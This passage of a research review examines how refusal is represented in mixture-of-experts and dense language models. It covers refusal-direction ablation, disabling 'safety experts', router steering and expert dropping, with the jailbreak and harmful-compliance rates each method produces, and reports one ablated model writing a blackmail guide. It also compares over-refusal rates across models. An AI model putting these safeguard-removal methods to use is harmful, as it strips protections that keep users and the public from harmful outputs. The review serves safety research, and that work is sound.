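Deciding to refuse and wording the refusal are harder to separate. Joad and colleagues found that pushing activations along any of their 11 directions produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The directions differed in the kind of refusal they produced, such as citing a policy or asking for more information. They also broke the activations down into many small features and found that the different kinds of refusal share a core set, while other features are specific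 to a style or subject. This suggests that a common decision to decline is distinct from the form it takes.

After Yamaguchi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Qwen3-8B, the model in one example responded to a request for a guide to blackmail by noting that blackmail is illegal in many jurisdictions. It then gave a step-by-step guide, labelled as hypothetical and not recommended. The response kept some of the language of a refusal even though the model no longer refused.

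Whether refusal can be changed without harming reasoning seems to depend on the method. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned the same two DeepSeek distillations on 700 examples to make them refuse more, and the models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by about 2% in relative terms. Removing a direction typically lowered accuracy by 5% to 30%. Fine-tuning can adjust many weights at once and keep the changes that do little damage, while removing a direction deletes everything along it. The benchmarks differ, and strengthening refusal may be easier than removing it. Still, the smaller loss suggests that at least some of the damage comes from the method, and that refusal and reasoning overlap less than the removal experiments indicate.

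## Where does refusal sit in a mixture-of-experts model?

Finding a refusal direction in the residual stream doesn't show which components produce refusal. Mixture-of-experts models make this easier to study because researchers can observe and disable each expert individually. If some experts dealt only with refusal, safety behaviour would have its own weights, separate from those used for planning.

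### How a layer picks and combines experts

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, set out the computation for a token whose vector is h. The router gives each expert a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

z_i = W_i · h

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_E))

W_i is the router's row of weights for expert i, and E is the number of experts in the layer. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest probabilities, a set called T. It rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 and uses them to weight the experts' outputs:

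w_i = p_i / (sum of p_j over T)

output = sum over T of w_i · Expert_i(h)

Suppose a layer has four experts, A to D, and uses the two with the highest router scores. The scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1, which give probabilities of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The layer keeps A and B and rescales their weights to 0.73 and 0.27. Each expert's output is a long vector, but here we track only how far it points along the refusal direction. If that is 1 for A, 5 for B and 10 for C, the layer adds 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 5, or about 2.1, along that direction. C's output points furthest towards refusal of the three, but it adds nothing because the router didn't select C.

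Some models skip the rescaling, including five of the nine studied in *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026), a paper on faster ways to run such models. Without rescaling, the layer in the example would add only 1.8.

GPT-OSS-20B sends each token to 4 of 32 experts in each of its 24 layers. Mixtral-8x7B uses 2 of 8 per layer. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of 128 in each of its 48 layers, for a total of 6,144 experts.

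### Three places for a safety signal

The refusal signal in the example could double in several ways:

| What changes | Calculation | Refusal signal after the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 5 | 2.1 |
| Attention adds 2.2 before the experts run | 2.2 + 2.1 | 4.3 |
| C's score rises from 0 to 1.5, so C replaces B | 0.62 × 1 + 0.38 × 10 | 4.4 |
| The same experts run, but A's output rises from 1 to 4 | 0.73 × 4 + 0.27 × 5 | 4.3 |

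The refusal signal could come from attention, from the choice of experts, or from what the chosen experts compute. A direction measured after the layer looks almost the same in all three cases. These sources also affect one another, because the router and the experts both read a vector that attention has already changed.

Of the three, the choice of experts matters most for the question of planning, because only that could give refusal its own weights. If refusal depends on attention or on what ordinary experts compute, it may be no easier to separate from planning in an MoE model than in a dense one.

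### Looking for safety experts

Researchers use the term *safety expert* for an expert that the router picks more often when a request is harmful or when the model refuses. To find such experts, Fayyaz and colleagues paired harmful requests with two replies, a stock refusal and a harmful answer. They ran both through the models and compared how often the router sent reply tokens to each expert:

Δ = A_refusal / N_refusal − A_harmful / N_harmful

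A is the number of tokens that went to the expert, and N is the total number of tokens in those replies. An expert that received 300 of 1,000 refusal tokens and 100 of 1,000 harmful-answer tokens would have a Δ of 0.2.

The researchers then adjusted the router's scores to favour the experts most associated with refusal. The largest increase in the share of safe responses was from 7% to 27%, for Qwen3-30B-A3B on a set of jailbreak prompts. The adjusted models still answered all 100 requests in a test of over-refusal, although that test counted only refusals that used familiar phrases.

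Changing the router's choices can therefore change refusal, but the favoured experts may not be responsible for the decision to refuse. The refusals were short, standard apologies, while the harmful answers were long and varied, so an expert could get a high Δ just by processing the words of an apology. However, Fayyaz and colleagues found most of these experts outside the layers that earlier work had linked to particular kinds of words, which is some evidence against that explanation.

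### Do some experts detect harm and others control the reply?

Lai, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEx*, propose that there are two kinds of safety expert, one that detects harmful content and one that controls the response. They counted how often each expert processed tokens for plain harmful requests, for jailbreak versions of the same requests, and for harmless requests. They repeated the count on many random samples and kept only the experts that were among the most active every time. Then they compared the lists:

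detection experts = most active on plain harmful requests and also on jailbreaks

control experts = most active on plain harmful requests but not on jailbreaks

If a jailbreak gets past a model's refusal without hiding the harm, the experts that stay active under the jailbreak would be detecting harm, and those that become inactive would normally produce the refusal.

To test the detection experts, the researchers trained linear probes on their outputs. The probes distinguished harmful from harmless prompts better than probes on randomly chosen experts nearby. To test the control experts, they disabled them and measured how often the models refused harmful requests:

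| Model | Control experts disabled | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 93.6% | 71.6% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 | 87.4% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 5 | 85.2% | 64.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 | 70.8% | 51.2% |

It is striking that 12 of 6,144 experts could matter so much, but about three quarters of the refusals survived in every model.

The detection and control labels are also uncertain, because neither definition uses the harmless requests. An expert that is active on every kind of text would be on both lists and count as a detection expert. An expert that handles short, direct instructions would count as a control expert if jailbreaks bury the instruction in a long story. Lai and colleagues report that the active experts on harmless requests resembled those on plain harmful ones, so some of their safety experts may be active whether or not a request is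 harmful.

Disabling busy experts would do general damage, and the researchers don't report the effect of disabling the same number of equally busy experts that have no link to safety. *RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to change the behaviour of MoE models, reproduced the method on six models. Average accuracy on a sample of 228 MMLU questions fell from 77.8% to 50.1%. The sample was small and the study was comparing the method with its own, but a loss of that size suggests that these experts do much more than control refusals.

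*RouterInterp* (2026) gives another reason for caution about "safety experts". It explains routing by breaking activations down into many small features, and it found that no single concept captures an expert's behaviour, though several features together make its routing understandable. A "safety expert" probably has several functions, one of which happens to be useful for refusing.

### How much refusal does one expert carry?

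Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, measured refusal in whole layers and in single experts. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, Mixtral-8x7B and OLMoE-1B-7B on 100 harmful requests, each with three kinds of system prompt (the developer's instructions that come before the user's request). One had no instructions, one briefly told the model to refuse harmful requests, and one gave longer safety guidelines.

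The researchers first estimated a refusal direction from the output of a whole layer, as a difference of means, and pushed the activations against it. Harmful-compliance rates rose to between 66% and 94%, from between 0% and 64%. They then did the same with a direction estimated from one expert's output and compared the two:

recovery = compliance with one expert's direction / compliance with the whole-layer direction

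In GPT-OSS-20B without a system prompt, the compliance rates were 73% and 94%, so the recovery was 78%. Recovery also averaged 78% over all models and prompts when the researchers could choose the best expert from a pool spread across the network, but only 54% when the expert had to be at the same location as the whole-layer direction. The layer where the residual stream is most sensitive is therefore often not the one whose experts carry the most usable signal. Marbut and colleagues conclude that refusal is spread unevenly over experts and layers.

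The recovery measure is flawed because it counts harmful answers that the model would have given anyway. OLMoE answered 64% of the requests when unaltered and 90% with the whole-layer direction, so an intervention that did nothing would "recover" 71%. Subtracting the unaltered rate from both figures changes the averages to roughly 73% and 45%, which widens the gap and strengthens the researchers' conclusion.

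The average of 54% also hides large differences between the models. The table gives the recovery for one expert at the fixed location.

| Model | No system prompt | Short instruction to refuse | Longer safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69% | 53% | 16% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 49% | 9% | 1% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 97% | 100% | 95% |

In OLMoE, which has weak safety training, one expert's direction had nearly the same effect as the whole layer's, but in Mixtral it had no effect. The 49% corresponds to a compliance rate of 45%, compared with 46% for the unaltered model.

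GPT-OSS-20B is harder to classify because the intervention removed almost all refusals but also disrupted many answers. With all three prompts combined, the fixed expert's direction left 3% of responses as refusals and 38% as full answers. The other 59% were neither. Some were garbled, and in others the model seemed to reason with itself about the request and how to respond safely.

Marbut and colleagues had made GPT-OSS-20B skip its chain of thought and begin its final answer immediately, because their method of choosing a direction depended on the answer's first word. When they disturbed refusal, some of the missing planning reappeared in those answers. They suspect that training has entangled safety with the format that controls the chain of thought. Their evidence comes partly from reading samples by hand, but the behavior resembles the endless or garbled reasoning that Yamaguchi and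 colleagues saw after removing a refusal direction from the same model.

### Do attention and experts carry different kinds of refusal?

Safety prompts widened the gap between experts and whole layers. At the fixed location, directions from one expert or from all the experts in the layer recovered an average of 76% without a system prompt and less than half with a safety prompt. Marbut and colleagues suggest that the experts may hold refusal learned in training, while attention may carry refusal requested in the system prompt. This fits earlier research, which found that feed-forward networks store what the model learned and attention retrieves information from the context.

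The experiment can't confirm the proposal, because the whole-layer direction includes the output of all earlier layers as well as the output of that layer's attention and experts. A refusal signal that bypasses one layer's experts could therefore have come from the experts in an earlier layer.

A safety prompt might also just make the refusal signal stronger. Suppose a model refuses whenever this signal is above 4, and the signal is 6 without a safety prompt and 9 with one. Removing the whole-layer direction lowers the signal by 6, and removing one expert's direction lowers it by 3. Without the prompt, either removal stops the refusal. With the prompt, removing the whole-layer direction still lowers the signal to 3, but removing the expert's direction leaves it at 6, so the model refuses. The expert's recovery would then fall sharply even if attention played no part. Marbut and colleagues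 say a direct test would have to isolate attention's contribution, as they did for the experts.

If the proposal is right, refusals might depend more on attention than on safety experts in models trained with deliberative alignment. These models learn to recall a safety policy in their chain of thought and apply it, so attention would read the policy much as it reads a system prompt. Nobody seems to have tested this.

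### Does routing show which experts matter?

Marbut and colleagues also tested whether they could identify the experts responsible for refusal from routing statistics. They compared how often each expert was the router's top choice at the end of 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. In GPT-OSS-20B and OLMoE, a few experts stood out clearly.

Those experts were mostly not the ones with the most effective directions. Across the nine combinations of model and prompt, the correlation between an expert's routing difference and its direction's effect on refusal ranged from −0.35 to 0.32. The researchers also compared directions from the experts that stood out with directions from randomly chosen experts. The directions from the experts that stood out were significantly better only in GPT-OSS-20B. Without a system prompt, they gave an average harmful-compliance rate of 32%, against 12% for those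 from the random experts. In Mixtral with a safety prompt, the directions from the random experts did better.

Counting only the router's top choice may exaggerate how specialised the experts are. In GPT-OSS-20B, the router chooses four of 32 experts and gives them only about 15% of its probability in total, compared with 12.5% if it had no preference. The top expert gets only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. Counting all four choices removed most of the apparent concentration.

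One possible explanation for the mismatch comes from Lai and colleagues. Comparing harmful with harmless prompts may identify the experts that detect harm, while the effective directions may come from the experts that control the response. This would fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that chat models represent harmfulness and refusal in different directions, but the explanation assumes that the two groups of experts are real.

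### Where in the network the decision forms

*How Models Say No* (COAI Research, 2026), a summary of the group's conference paper, looks at where refusal arises across the layers of GPT-OSS-20B. Probes could tell harmful from harmless content with 91% accuracy less than a third of the way through the layers, but refusal wasn't settled until more than four fifths of the way through.

COAI Research calls this the "knowing-acting gap". Every token passes through all the layers, so the gap occurs within the computation for a single token, not between planning and answering. A model with no chain of thought would have it too. A long chain of thought contains thousands of tokens, and knowing the layers where the gap occurs doesn't tell us at which token the model decides.

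The group also identified features that were active only on harmful prompts. Removing them made refusals disappear, but adding them to harmless prompts had no effect, even at high strength. Recognising harm was necessary for refusal but not sufficient. This is causal evidence for the separation that earlier studies of chat models suggested. The model tested can reason, although it is unclear from the summary whether it did so during the tests.

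COAI Research also found that a single direction at one layer captured almost all of the control over refusal. This is compatible with Marbut and colleagues' finding that refusal is spread over many experts and layers, because many components can write to the same direction. For example, ten experts could each supply a tenth of the refusal signal along one direction, which would then carry the whole signal. The direction describes how the model represents refusal but doesn't identify the experts that produce it.

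### The same experts can produce either reply

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the router sends refusals to different experts than compliant replies. They attached either a refusal or a compliant reply to each harmful request and compared the eight most used experts in each layer as the model processed the reply. As a control, they compared refusals of two different requests.

| Model | Experts shared by a refusal and a compliant reply to the same request | Experts shared by refusals of different requests |
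|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.92 of 8 | 5.34 of 8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.18 of 8 | 6.71 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 7.84 of 8 | 5.79 of 8 |

In all three models, a refusal and a compliant reply shared more experts than refusals of different requests did. If the router had a separate route for refusals, the refusals should have shared more.

Two further tests supported this. The researchers measured changes in routing using a divergence that is 0 when routing is identical and grows as it differs. Adding text that made the model refuse harmless coding or translation tasks gave divergences of only 0.01 and 0.03, while switching from coding to translation gave 0.41. They also rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones on the same topic, such as getting a legal identity document instead of stealing someone's identity. These pairs differed by 0.10, against about 0.23 for random pairs. *RASET* (Zhang,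 Li and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author, also reports that routing follows the topic of a request more than whether the reply is a refusal.

An average over all layers could easily miss a small group of safety experts, though. In GPT-OSS-20B, an average of 7.92 shared experts out of 8 per layer leaves a difference of about two experts across all 24 layers. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the same calculation gives about 39, more than three times the 12 control experts that Lai and colleagues disabled. The researchers acknowledge that their results don't rule out experts associated with particular behaviours.

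They then tried to change behaviour while leaving routing alone. If we add a change u to the vector h, the router's scores become

W(h + u) = Wh + Wu

If Wu is zero, adding u to h doesn't change the router's scores. Suppose h has three numbers and the router uses only the first two. Changing the third doesn't change which experts are chosen, but it changes their input and can change their output. The researchers' method keeps only the part of a change that doesn't affect the router's scores, and also corrects the routing in later layers.

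Holding the routing fixed made interventions far more effective. In Mixtral, keeping the original routing raised the average success rate of four existing methods for changing a model's behaviour from 9.5% to 51.8%. Across six models, the new method raised accuracy on a test of truthfulness from 41.0% to 58.6%. When the researchers pushed the models towards harmful compliance, the compliance rate averaged 14.6% if the routing could change and 53.3% if it was fixed.

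So a model's refusal can change while the same experts process its tokens, which is good evidence that refusal does not need its own route through the network. The result doesn't show whether refusal depends on attention or on what the experts compute, because the altered vector also reaches the attention heads in later layers. The intervention also lowered the average MMLU score by ten points, so it didn't cleanly separate refusal from general ability.

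These results don't conflict with Fayyaz and colleagues' success with changing the routing. In the four-expert example, forcing the router to pick C raises the refusal signal from 2.1 to 4.4, and would do so even if the model never used C when it refused on its own. We therefore need to compare natural routing to learn whether the router picks an expert during ordinary refusals, because changing the routing only shows what the expert can do once picked.

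### After a long chain of thought

Nearly all of this evidence concerns the prompt and the opening of the answer. Fayyaz and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues studied replies that came directly after the request, and Marbut and colleagues skipped the chain of thought in the one reasoning model they tested.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that refusal can depend heavily on the experts used at the start of a response. They dropped about a third of the experts that each token would normally use and tested the models with a jailbreak that tells them not to refuse. Harmful compliance rose by 18.4 percentage points in Qwen1.5-MoE, 9.5 in OLMoE and 6.6 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, while MMLU accuracy fell by less than two points. When they used all the usual experts for the prompt and the first generated token, and the reduced set afterwards, at most 0.9 points of the increase remained.

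In a reasoning model, the first generated token usually opens the chain of thought, so the same sensitivity would affect the start of planning rather than a later check. GPT-OSS-20B, which reasoned before answering in this study, showed no significant change under that jailbreak. Its reasoning may have made up for the missing experts. But GPT-OSS-20B also rescales its experts' weights, unlike the three models that became less safe. Without rescaling, dropping experts shrinks the whole layer's contribution, so the difference may have nothing to do with reasoning.

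The usual method of finding safety experts, which lists the most active experts, would also tend to miss a late check. Suppose Qwen3-30B-A3B writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning and a 50-token refusal, and one expert processes every token of the refusal and nothing else. That expert receives 4.8% of the tokens. The average expert receives 6.25%, because 8 of 128 experts are active for each token. The list would therefore leave out an expert used only for the refusal.

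Counting only the tokens around the boundary would avoid this problem but create others. A late check might use the same experts whether or not it refuses, with the outcome depending on what attention has carried forward from the plan, so identical routing at those tokens would not rule out a check. Different routing would not establish one either, because the model is also switching from working through a problem to addressing a user, and routing responds strongly to that kind of change in content.

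## Do differences between models come from architecture or from training?

Besides architecture, the models that researchers compare usually differ in size, in how they learned to reason and in how much safety training they had. Any of these differences could affect how a model refuses.

The claim is that safety behaviour is easier to separate in MoE models than in dense models. Some experts could specialise in refusing, and training on mathematics would barely change them because the router would seldom send them maths tokens. In a dense model, every maths token passes through the same weights that help the model refuse, so learning to reason could overwrite refusal.

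The reverse is also plausible. Zhang and colleagues found that routing depends more on the topic of a request than on whether the reply is a refusal. An MoE model might therefore have to learn refusal separately in the experts for each topic, such as chemistry or fraud, where it would be mixed with knowledge of the subject. A dense model uses the same feed-forward weights for every topic, so it might learn one general refusal that is easier to isolate.

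Most of the evidence covers only how often models refuse, and a model that refuses more often does not necessarily keep refusal more separate from planning. Fine-tuning on harmless maths problems is a better test because it changes how a model plans, and researchers can then check whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

### How well do the pairs match?

*Thinking Hard, Going Misaligned* (Yan, Xu and He, 2025) tested whether mixture-of-experts (MoE) models are less vulnerable than dense ones. Three dense models and their MoE counterparts were given 300 malicious requests from the HEx-PHI collection. The MoE model had the lower harmful-compliance rate in each pair: 7.4% against 10.8% for Qwen3, 9.7% against 18.4% for Microsoft's Phi models, and 34.6% against 75.8% for Mistral's models.

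The researchers acknowledge that this comparison was not controlled. The gap between the Qwen3 models is about ten responses out of 300, which could be due to chance. Mistral-7B answered three quarters of the malicious requests, so it probably had little safety training. That may explain its gap with Mixtral better than the router does.

A revised version of the paper uses four pairs. The researchers tried to match each pair on training data, training pipeline, release date and the number of parameters used per token. They give these sizes, in billions of parameters:

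| Dense model | MoE model | Dense size | MoE size, total | MoE size, used per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | OLMoE-7x1B | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4 | 30 | 3 |
| Phi3.5-Tiny | Phi3.5-MoE | 4 | 42 | 7 |
| Mistral-7B | Mixtral-8x7B | 7 | 56 | 12 |

The MoE models use about as many parameters per token as the dense models, but have 7 to 10.5 times as many in total. No MoE and dense pair can match on both per-token and total parameters, because only the dense model uses all its parameters for every token. If the MoE model refuses more reliably, the reason may be its larger total number of parameters.

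Only the Qwen3 models are reasoning models. Turning on their thinking mode raised the harmful-compliance rate in every size the researchers tested:

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (dense) | 10.8% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B (dense) | 9.8% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-32B (dense) | 7.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (MoE) | 7.4% | 14.1% |

The MoE model had the lowest rate in both modes. It looks much less vulnerable to thinking than Qwen3-32B, which has about the same total size. With thinking on, its rate is 1.6 points lower than Qwen3-8B's, a difference of about five responses. The dense models differ from one another by up to 7.4 points, so the size of the MoE advantage depends heavily on which dense model we compare it with.

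### Teaching the models maths

Yan and colleagues then fine-tuned all eight models on GSM8K, a set of more than 7,400 primary-school maths problems. As a control, they kept the story in each problem but replaced the calculation with a question whose answer the model could copy from the text. For example, instead of asking how many clips Natalia sold, the control asks what she sold. The difference between the two results is the part of the change that comes from learning to reason.

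The table gives the change in harmful compliance after maths training, in percentage points. The last two columns show this change minus the change after training on the control questions.

| Pair | Dense, after maths | MoE, after maths | Dense, minus control | MoE, minus control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | +0.3 | −0.4 | +5.1 | +4.0 |
| Qwen3 | +8.7 | −0.1 | +10.9 | +3.6 |
| Phi | +5.8 | 0.0 | +6.3 | +5.3 |
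| Mistral | +11.3 | +16.6 | +4.1 | +3.3 |

After maths training alone, the dense model worsened more in three of the four pairs. In the fourth, Mixtral worsened more than Mistral-7B, but it also worsened by 13.3 points after the control questions, so most of its change had little to do with reasoning. Subtracting the control result leaves the dense model more affected in every pair.

This is the best evidence for the claim that dense models are more vulnerable, but three of the four gaps are only about one point, or three responses out of 300. The researchers say repeating a measurement can change a rate by up to a point. The earlier version of the paper lists Mixtral's change after the same maths training as 14.2 points, not 16.6. Only the Qwen3 gap, at 7.3 points, is clearly larger than this noise.

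A test without fine-tuning produced a similar pattern. The researchers put worked examples in the prompt, some showing low-effort reasoning, such as relying on shortcuts, and others serving as controls. Compared with the controls, the low-effort examples raised harmful compliance more in the dense model than in its MoE counterpart in 10 of 12 comparisons.

The fine-tuning result could also arise without any safety experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average expert processes only one sixteenth of the training tokens, so the same problems may change an MoE model's feed-forward networks less than a dense model's. The models may therefore not have learned equally much from the same problems.

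It is also unclear whether better reasoning caused the harm in the pair with the largest gap. The first version of the paper tracked maths accuracy and harmful compliance over seven checkpoints during training. The two rose together in Phi3-4B and Mistral-7B, with correlations above 0.9. In Qwen3-4B, which could already solve nearly all the GSM8K problems, the correlation was −0.14.

### Do maths and refusal use the same neurons?

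To explain the MoE advantage, Yan and colleagues looked for neurons in the feed-forward networks that were among the 100 most commonly active both on maths problems and on malicious requests. Every layer of Qwen3-4B contained shared neurons, but 83% of the layers in the MoE model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, contained none. The researchers infer that the MoE model handles reasoning and safety separately.

An MoE layer would show less overlap even if neither skill had its own experts, because it has many more neurons. Suppose a dense layer has 10,000 neurons and an MoE layer has 100,000, and we pick 100 at random for maths and another 100 for harmful requests. The two sets would share no neurons about 37% of the time in the dense layer and about 90% of the time in the MoE layer. The MoE model's overlap is therefore roughly what chance alone might produce, while the dense model's overlap does suggest real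 sharing.

The comparison also mixes topic with safety, because arithmetic and crime are different subjects and routing depends on the subject. A fairer comparison would use harmful and harmless requests on the same topic. The researchers say further intervention studies are needed to confirm that they have identified the right experts.

The revised version measures the overlap between reasoning and safety more directly. It combines how much activity the model loses on safety prompts (a) and gains on maths prompts (b) during maths training.

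score = 2ab / (a + b)

If a and b are both 0.4, the score is 0.4. If a is 0.8 and b is 0, the score is 0, because the model lost safety-related activity without gaining any for maths. In Qwen3-4B, the score correlated at 0.89 with the rise in harmful compliance across eight checkpoints. The average correlation over four dense models was 0.65, compared with 0.06 for random neurons.

The researchers calculated these scores only for dense models and left MoE models to future work. Their attention analysis covers only Qwen3-4B. When they added the empty reasoning block that turns thinking off, several attention heads shifted attention to it, and the model refused more often. So neither analysis can show that the two architectures differ.

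### Two MoE models at opposite ends

In *SafeRBench*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 19 reasoning models on 1,128 harmful requests. GPT-4o divided each chain of thought into short segments and labelled their purpose. The researchers measured the share of each chain that was directly harmful and scored how risky each answer was. Their overall safety score combines ten measures and runs from 0 to 100.

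| Model | Harmful share of reasoning | Answer risk | Overall safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (dense) | 4.7 | 10.2 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-14B (dense) | 3.6 | 5.8 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-32B (dense) | 1.9 | 4.3 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (MoE) | 3.0 | 3.2 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (MoE) | 16.6 | 20.7 | 54.0 |

The smaller MoE model was the safest of all 19 models, and the larger one scored about the same as the dense Qwen3-1.7B. The two MoE models differ more in safety than any two dense models in the table, so the router alone can't explain how safe a Qwen3 model is.

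Thinking also affected the models differently. It made answers riskier in the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, and safer in the mid-sized models. In the 235-billion-parameter model it made them riskier again, which Gao and colleagues attribute to an "always-help" tendency, in which the model treats a malicious goal as reasonable and then gives a more practical answer.

The 235B model is both the largest Qwen3 model in the test and an MoE model, and there is no dense model of the same size to compare it with. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, it also went through several stages of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. Qwen3-8B skipped those stages and learned to reason by imitating the 235B model, yet it scored 12.5 points higher on safety.

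The DeepSeek-R1 family shows the opposite pattern. The full model, a 671-billion-parameter MoE model, scored 51.4, while its six dense distillations scored between 33.8 and 42.3. But the full model is nearly ten times as large as the largest distillation and had a round of reinforcement learning for safety. No such training is documented for the two distillations that Yamaguchi and colleagues studied.

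The effect of thinking on mid-sized models is disputed. Yan and colleagues found that it raised harmful compliance in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, as did Mao and colleagues. Gao and colleagues used different requests and scored how risky and practical an answer was, so the results may not conflict directly. Still, they make it hard to describe one general effect of thinking that architecture could change.

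Across the 19 models, those with a larger share of harmful reasoning tended to give riskier answers, with a rank correlation of about 0.92. The larger Qwen3 MoE model had much more harmful reasoning than the smaller one and gave much riskier answers. A check that worked independently of the plan should have weakened this link, but nothing in these figures suggests that MoE models have such a check.

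### Refusal without attention

Replacing attention is a much larger change than adding experts. State-space models, such as Falcon-Mamba, carry information forward in a running state that they update at each token, instead of using attention to look back at earlier tokens. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) asked whether such models represent refusal as transformers do.

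They ran the same prompts through two models and looked for a rotation that would turn one model's activations into the other's:

r_target = R · r_source, where RᵀR = I

Here r_source is the refusal direction in the first model and R is the rotation. Because RᵀR = I, R preserves all lengths and angles, so it has little freedom to create a false match. When R was fitted on deliberately mismatched prompts, a harm probe carried over from the first model scored 0.33, worse than guessing. With the correct pairs it scored 1.00, and on a hard, held-out category of requests it scored 0.75, close to the 0.78 of the second model's own probe.

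They then removed the rotated direction from the second model. The table shows harmful-compliance rates when the direction came from Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer.

| Model and component | Unaltered | Llama's direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba (state-space) | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6 (recurrent) | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2 (hybrid), state-space part | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
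| Zamba2 (hybrid), attention part | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

Removing Llama's direction from Falcon-Mamba had about the same effect as removing Falcon-Mamba's own direction, which gave 41.5%. The evidence is weaker for RWKV-6, where removing even a random direction did considerable damage, and for the attention part of Zamba2.

The models differ in where researchers can best read the refusal direction. The researchers could strengthen refusal with a direction estimated from a layer's own output, which comes from attention in a transformer and from the state-space block in Falcon-Mamba. In Falcon-Mamba, this direction cut a jailbreak's success rate from 98% to 6%, and it worked equally well when added to the residual stream. A direction estimated from the residual stream itself gave a 100% success rate, although much of that was garbled text that the judge counted as compliance.

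The requirement to read at this location is too strong as a general rule, since directions estimated from the residual stream removed refusals in a 2024 study of 13 chat models. The similarity across architectures is more convincing, but it may come from training. Developers probably use overlapping web text and similar examples of refusal, which could lead quite different networks to the same representation.

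Bosco and Srinivasan tested no MoE models and no reasoning models. An MoE model differs from a dense transformer much less than a state-space model does, so it is unlikely to represent refusal in a completely different way. But even if MoE and dense models share a refusal direction, refusal may be harder to separate from planning in one than in the other, because the plan may affect that direction more.

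### Three ways to learn

If training explains the differences, the link between reasoning and refusal should depend on how a model learned to reason. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied models that learned in three main ways, and there is reason to expect a different link for each.

The two DeepSeek distillations learned by imitating about 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1. If they inherited R1's link between how a chain of thought opens and how it ends, their refusals would depend on the opening wording. A dense student could learn this link from a mixture-of-experts teacher because it trains only on the teacher's text.

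In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own reasoning and gets rewards for good results. A chain of thought that changes the answer can lead to a reward, so the model is more likely to develop reasoning that affects its answers. But if the rewards cover only maths and code, they do nothing to preserve its refusals of harmful requests.

Deliberative alignment first trains the model on examples that recall and reason about a written safety policy. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which a judge model that takes safety into account rewards the model's responses. This method deliberately makes refusal part of planning, so we expect refusal to be less separable from the chain of thought, whether the model is dense or MoE.

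We can't attribute the slower decisions that Yamaguchi and colleagues saw in GPT-OSS-20B to its architecture. It is the only MoE model of the four they studied, but it is also the largest, the only one trained directly with reinforcement learning, and the only one with deliberative alignment.

Other results also suggest that the router does not explain the differences between models. Yin and colleagues found a refusal cliff in dense distilled models but little or none in Phi-4-Reasoning, which is also dense. Marbut and colleagues found that a single expert's direction had nearly the full effect on refusal in OLMoE but none in Mixtral, although both are MoE models.

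### Changing the training and nothing else

Ri and colleagues come closest to a controlled test of training. GPT-OSS-20B was the only MoE model among their four, and its first-token probe scored 0.94 on the pooled prompts, within the dense models' range of 0.90 to 0.97. However, it had the lowest harmful compliance and the highest over-refusal of the four. The researchers then fine-tuned each model with six published safety methods, which left its architecture unchanged.

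| Model and training | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, unaltered | 86.9% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-8B after ThinkSafe | 30.9% | 44.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, unaltered | 26.5% | 44.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B after STAR-1 | 71.7% | 14.8% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think, unaltered | 70.6% | 21.2% |

ThinkSafe trains a model on safety reasoning that the model wrote itself. It gave the dense Qwen3-8B almost the same profile as the unaltered GPT-OSS-20B. STAR-1 trains a model on 1,000 examples of safety reasoning from an outside source, and made GPT-OSS-20B behave much like the unaltered Olmo-3-7B-Think. Training can therefore produce differences in refusal, in either direction, nearly as large as any between the four models.

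STAR-1 is meant to make models safer, and it lowered harmful compliance in the three dense models, so it is odd that GPT-OSS-20B became less safe. Imitating outside reasoning may have replaced what GPT-OSS-20B had learned through deliberative alignment. Alternatively, MoE models may respond worse to this kind of fine-tuning, but we can't tell which explanation is right from only one MoE model.

Training also changed how early the outcome became readable. Methods that used outside reasoning lowered the first-token probe's score by an average of 0.11, more than the spread among the four original models. Methods that used a model's own reasoning left the score about the same.

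One difference fits the idea that GPT-OSS-20B uses its reasoning more than the other models do. Its reasoning chains switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance 0.32 times on average, compared with 0.66 to 1.43 times in the dense models. But about 28% of its switches changed the answers significantly, compared with 8% to 21% of theirs. Deliberative alignment would be expected to have this effect, though the totals are small and GPT-OSS-20B also differs from the dense models in other ways.

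### What each comparison varies

| Comparison | Result | What differs besides architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues: three pairs without fine-tuning | MoE models complied less with harmful requests | Total size, and probably the amount of safety training |
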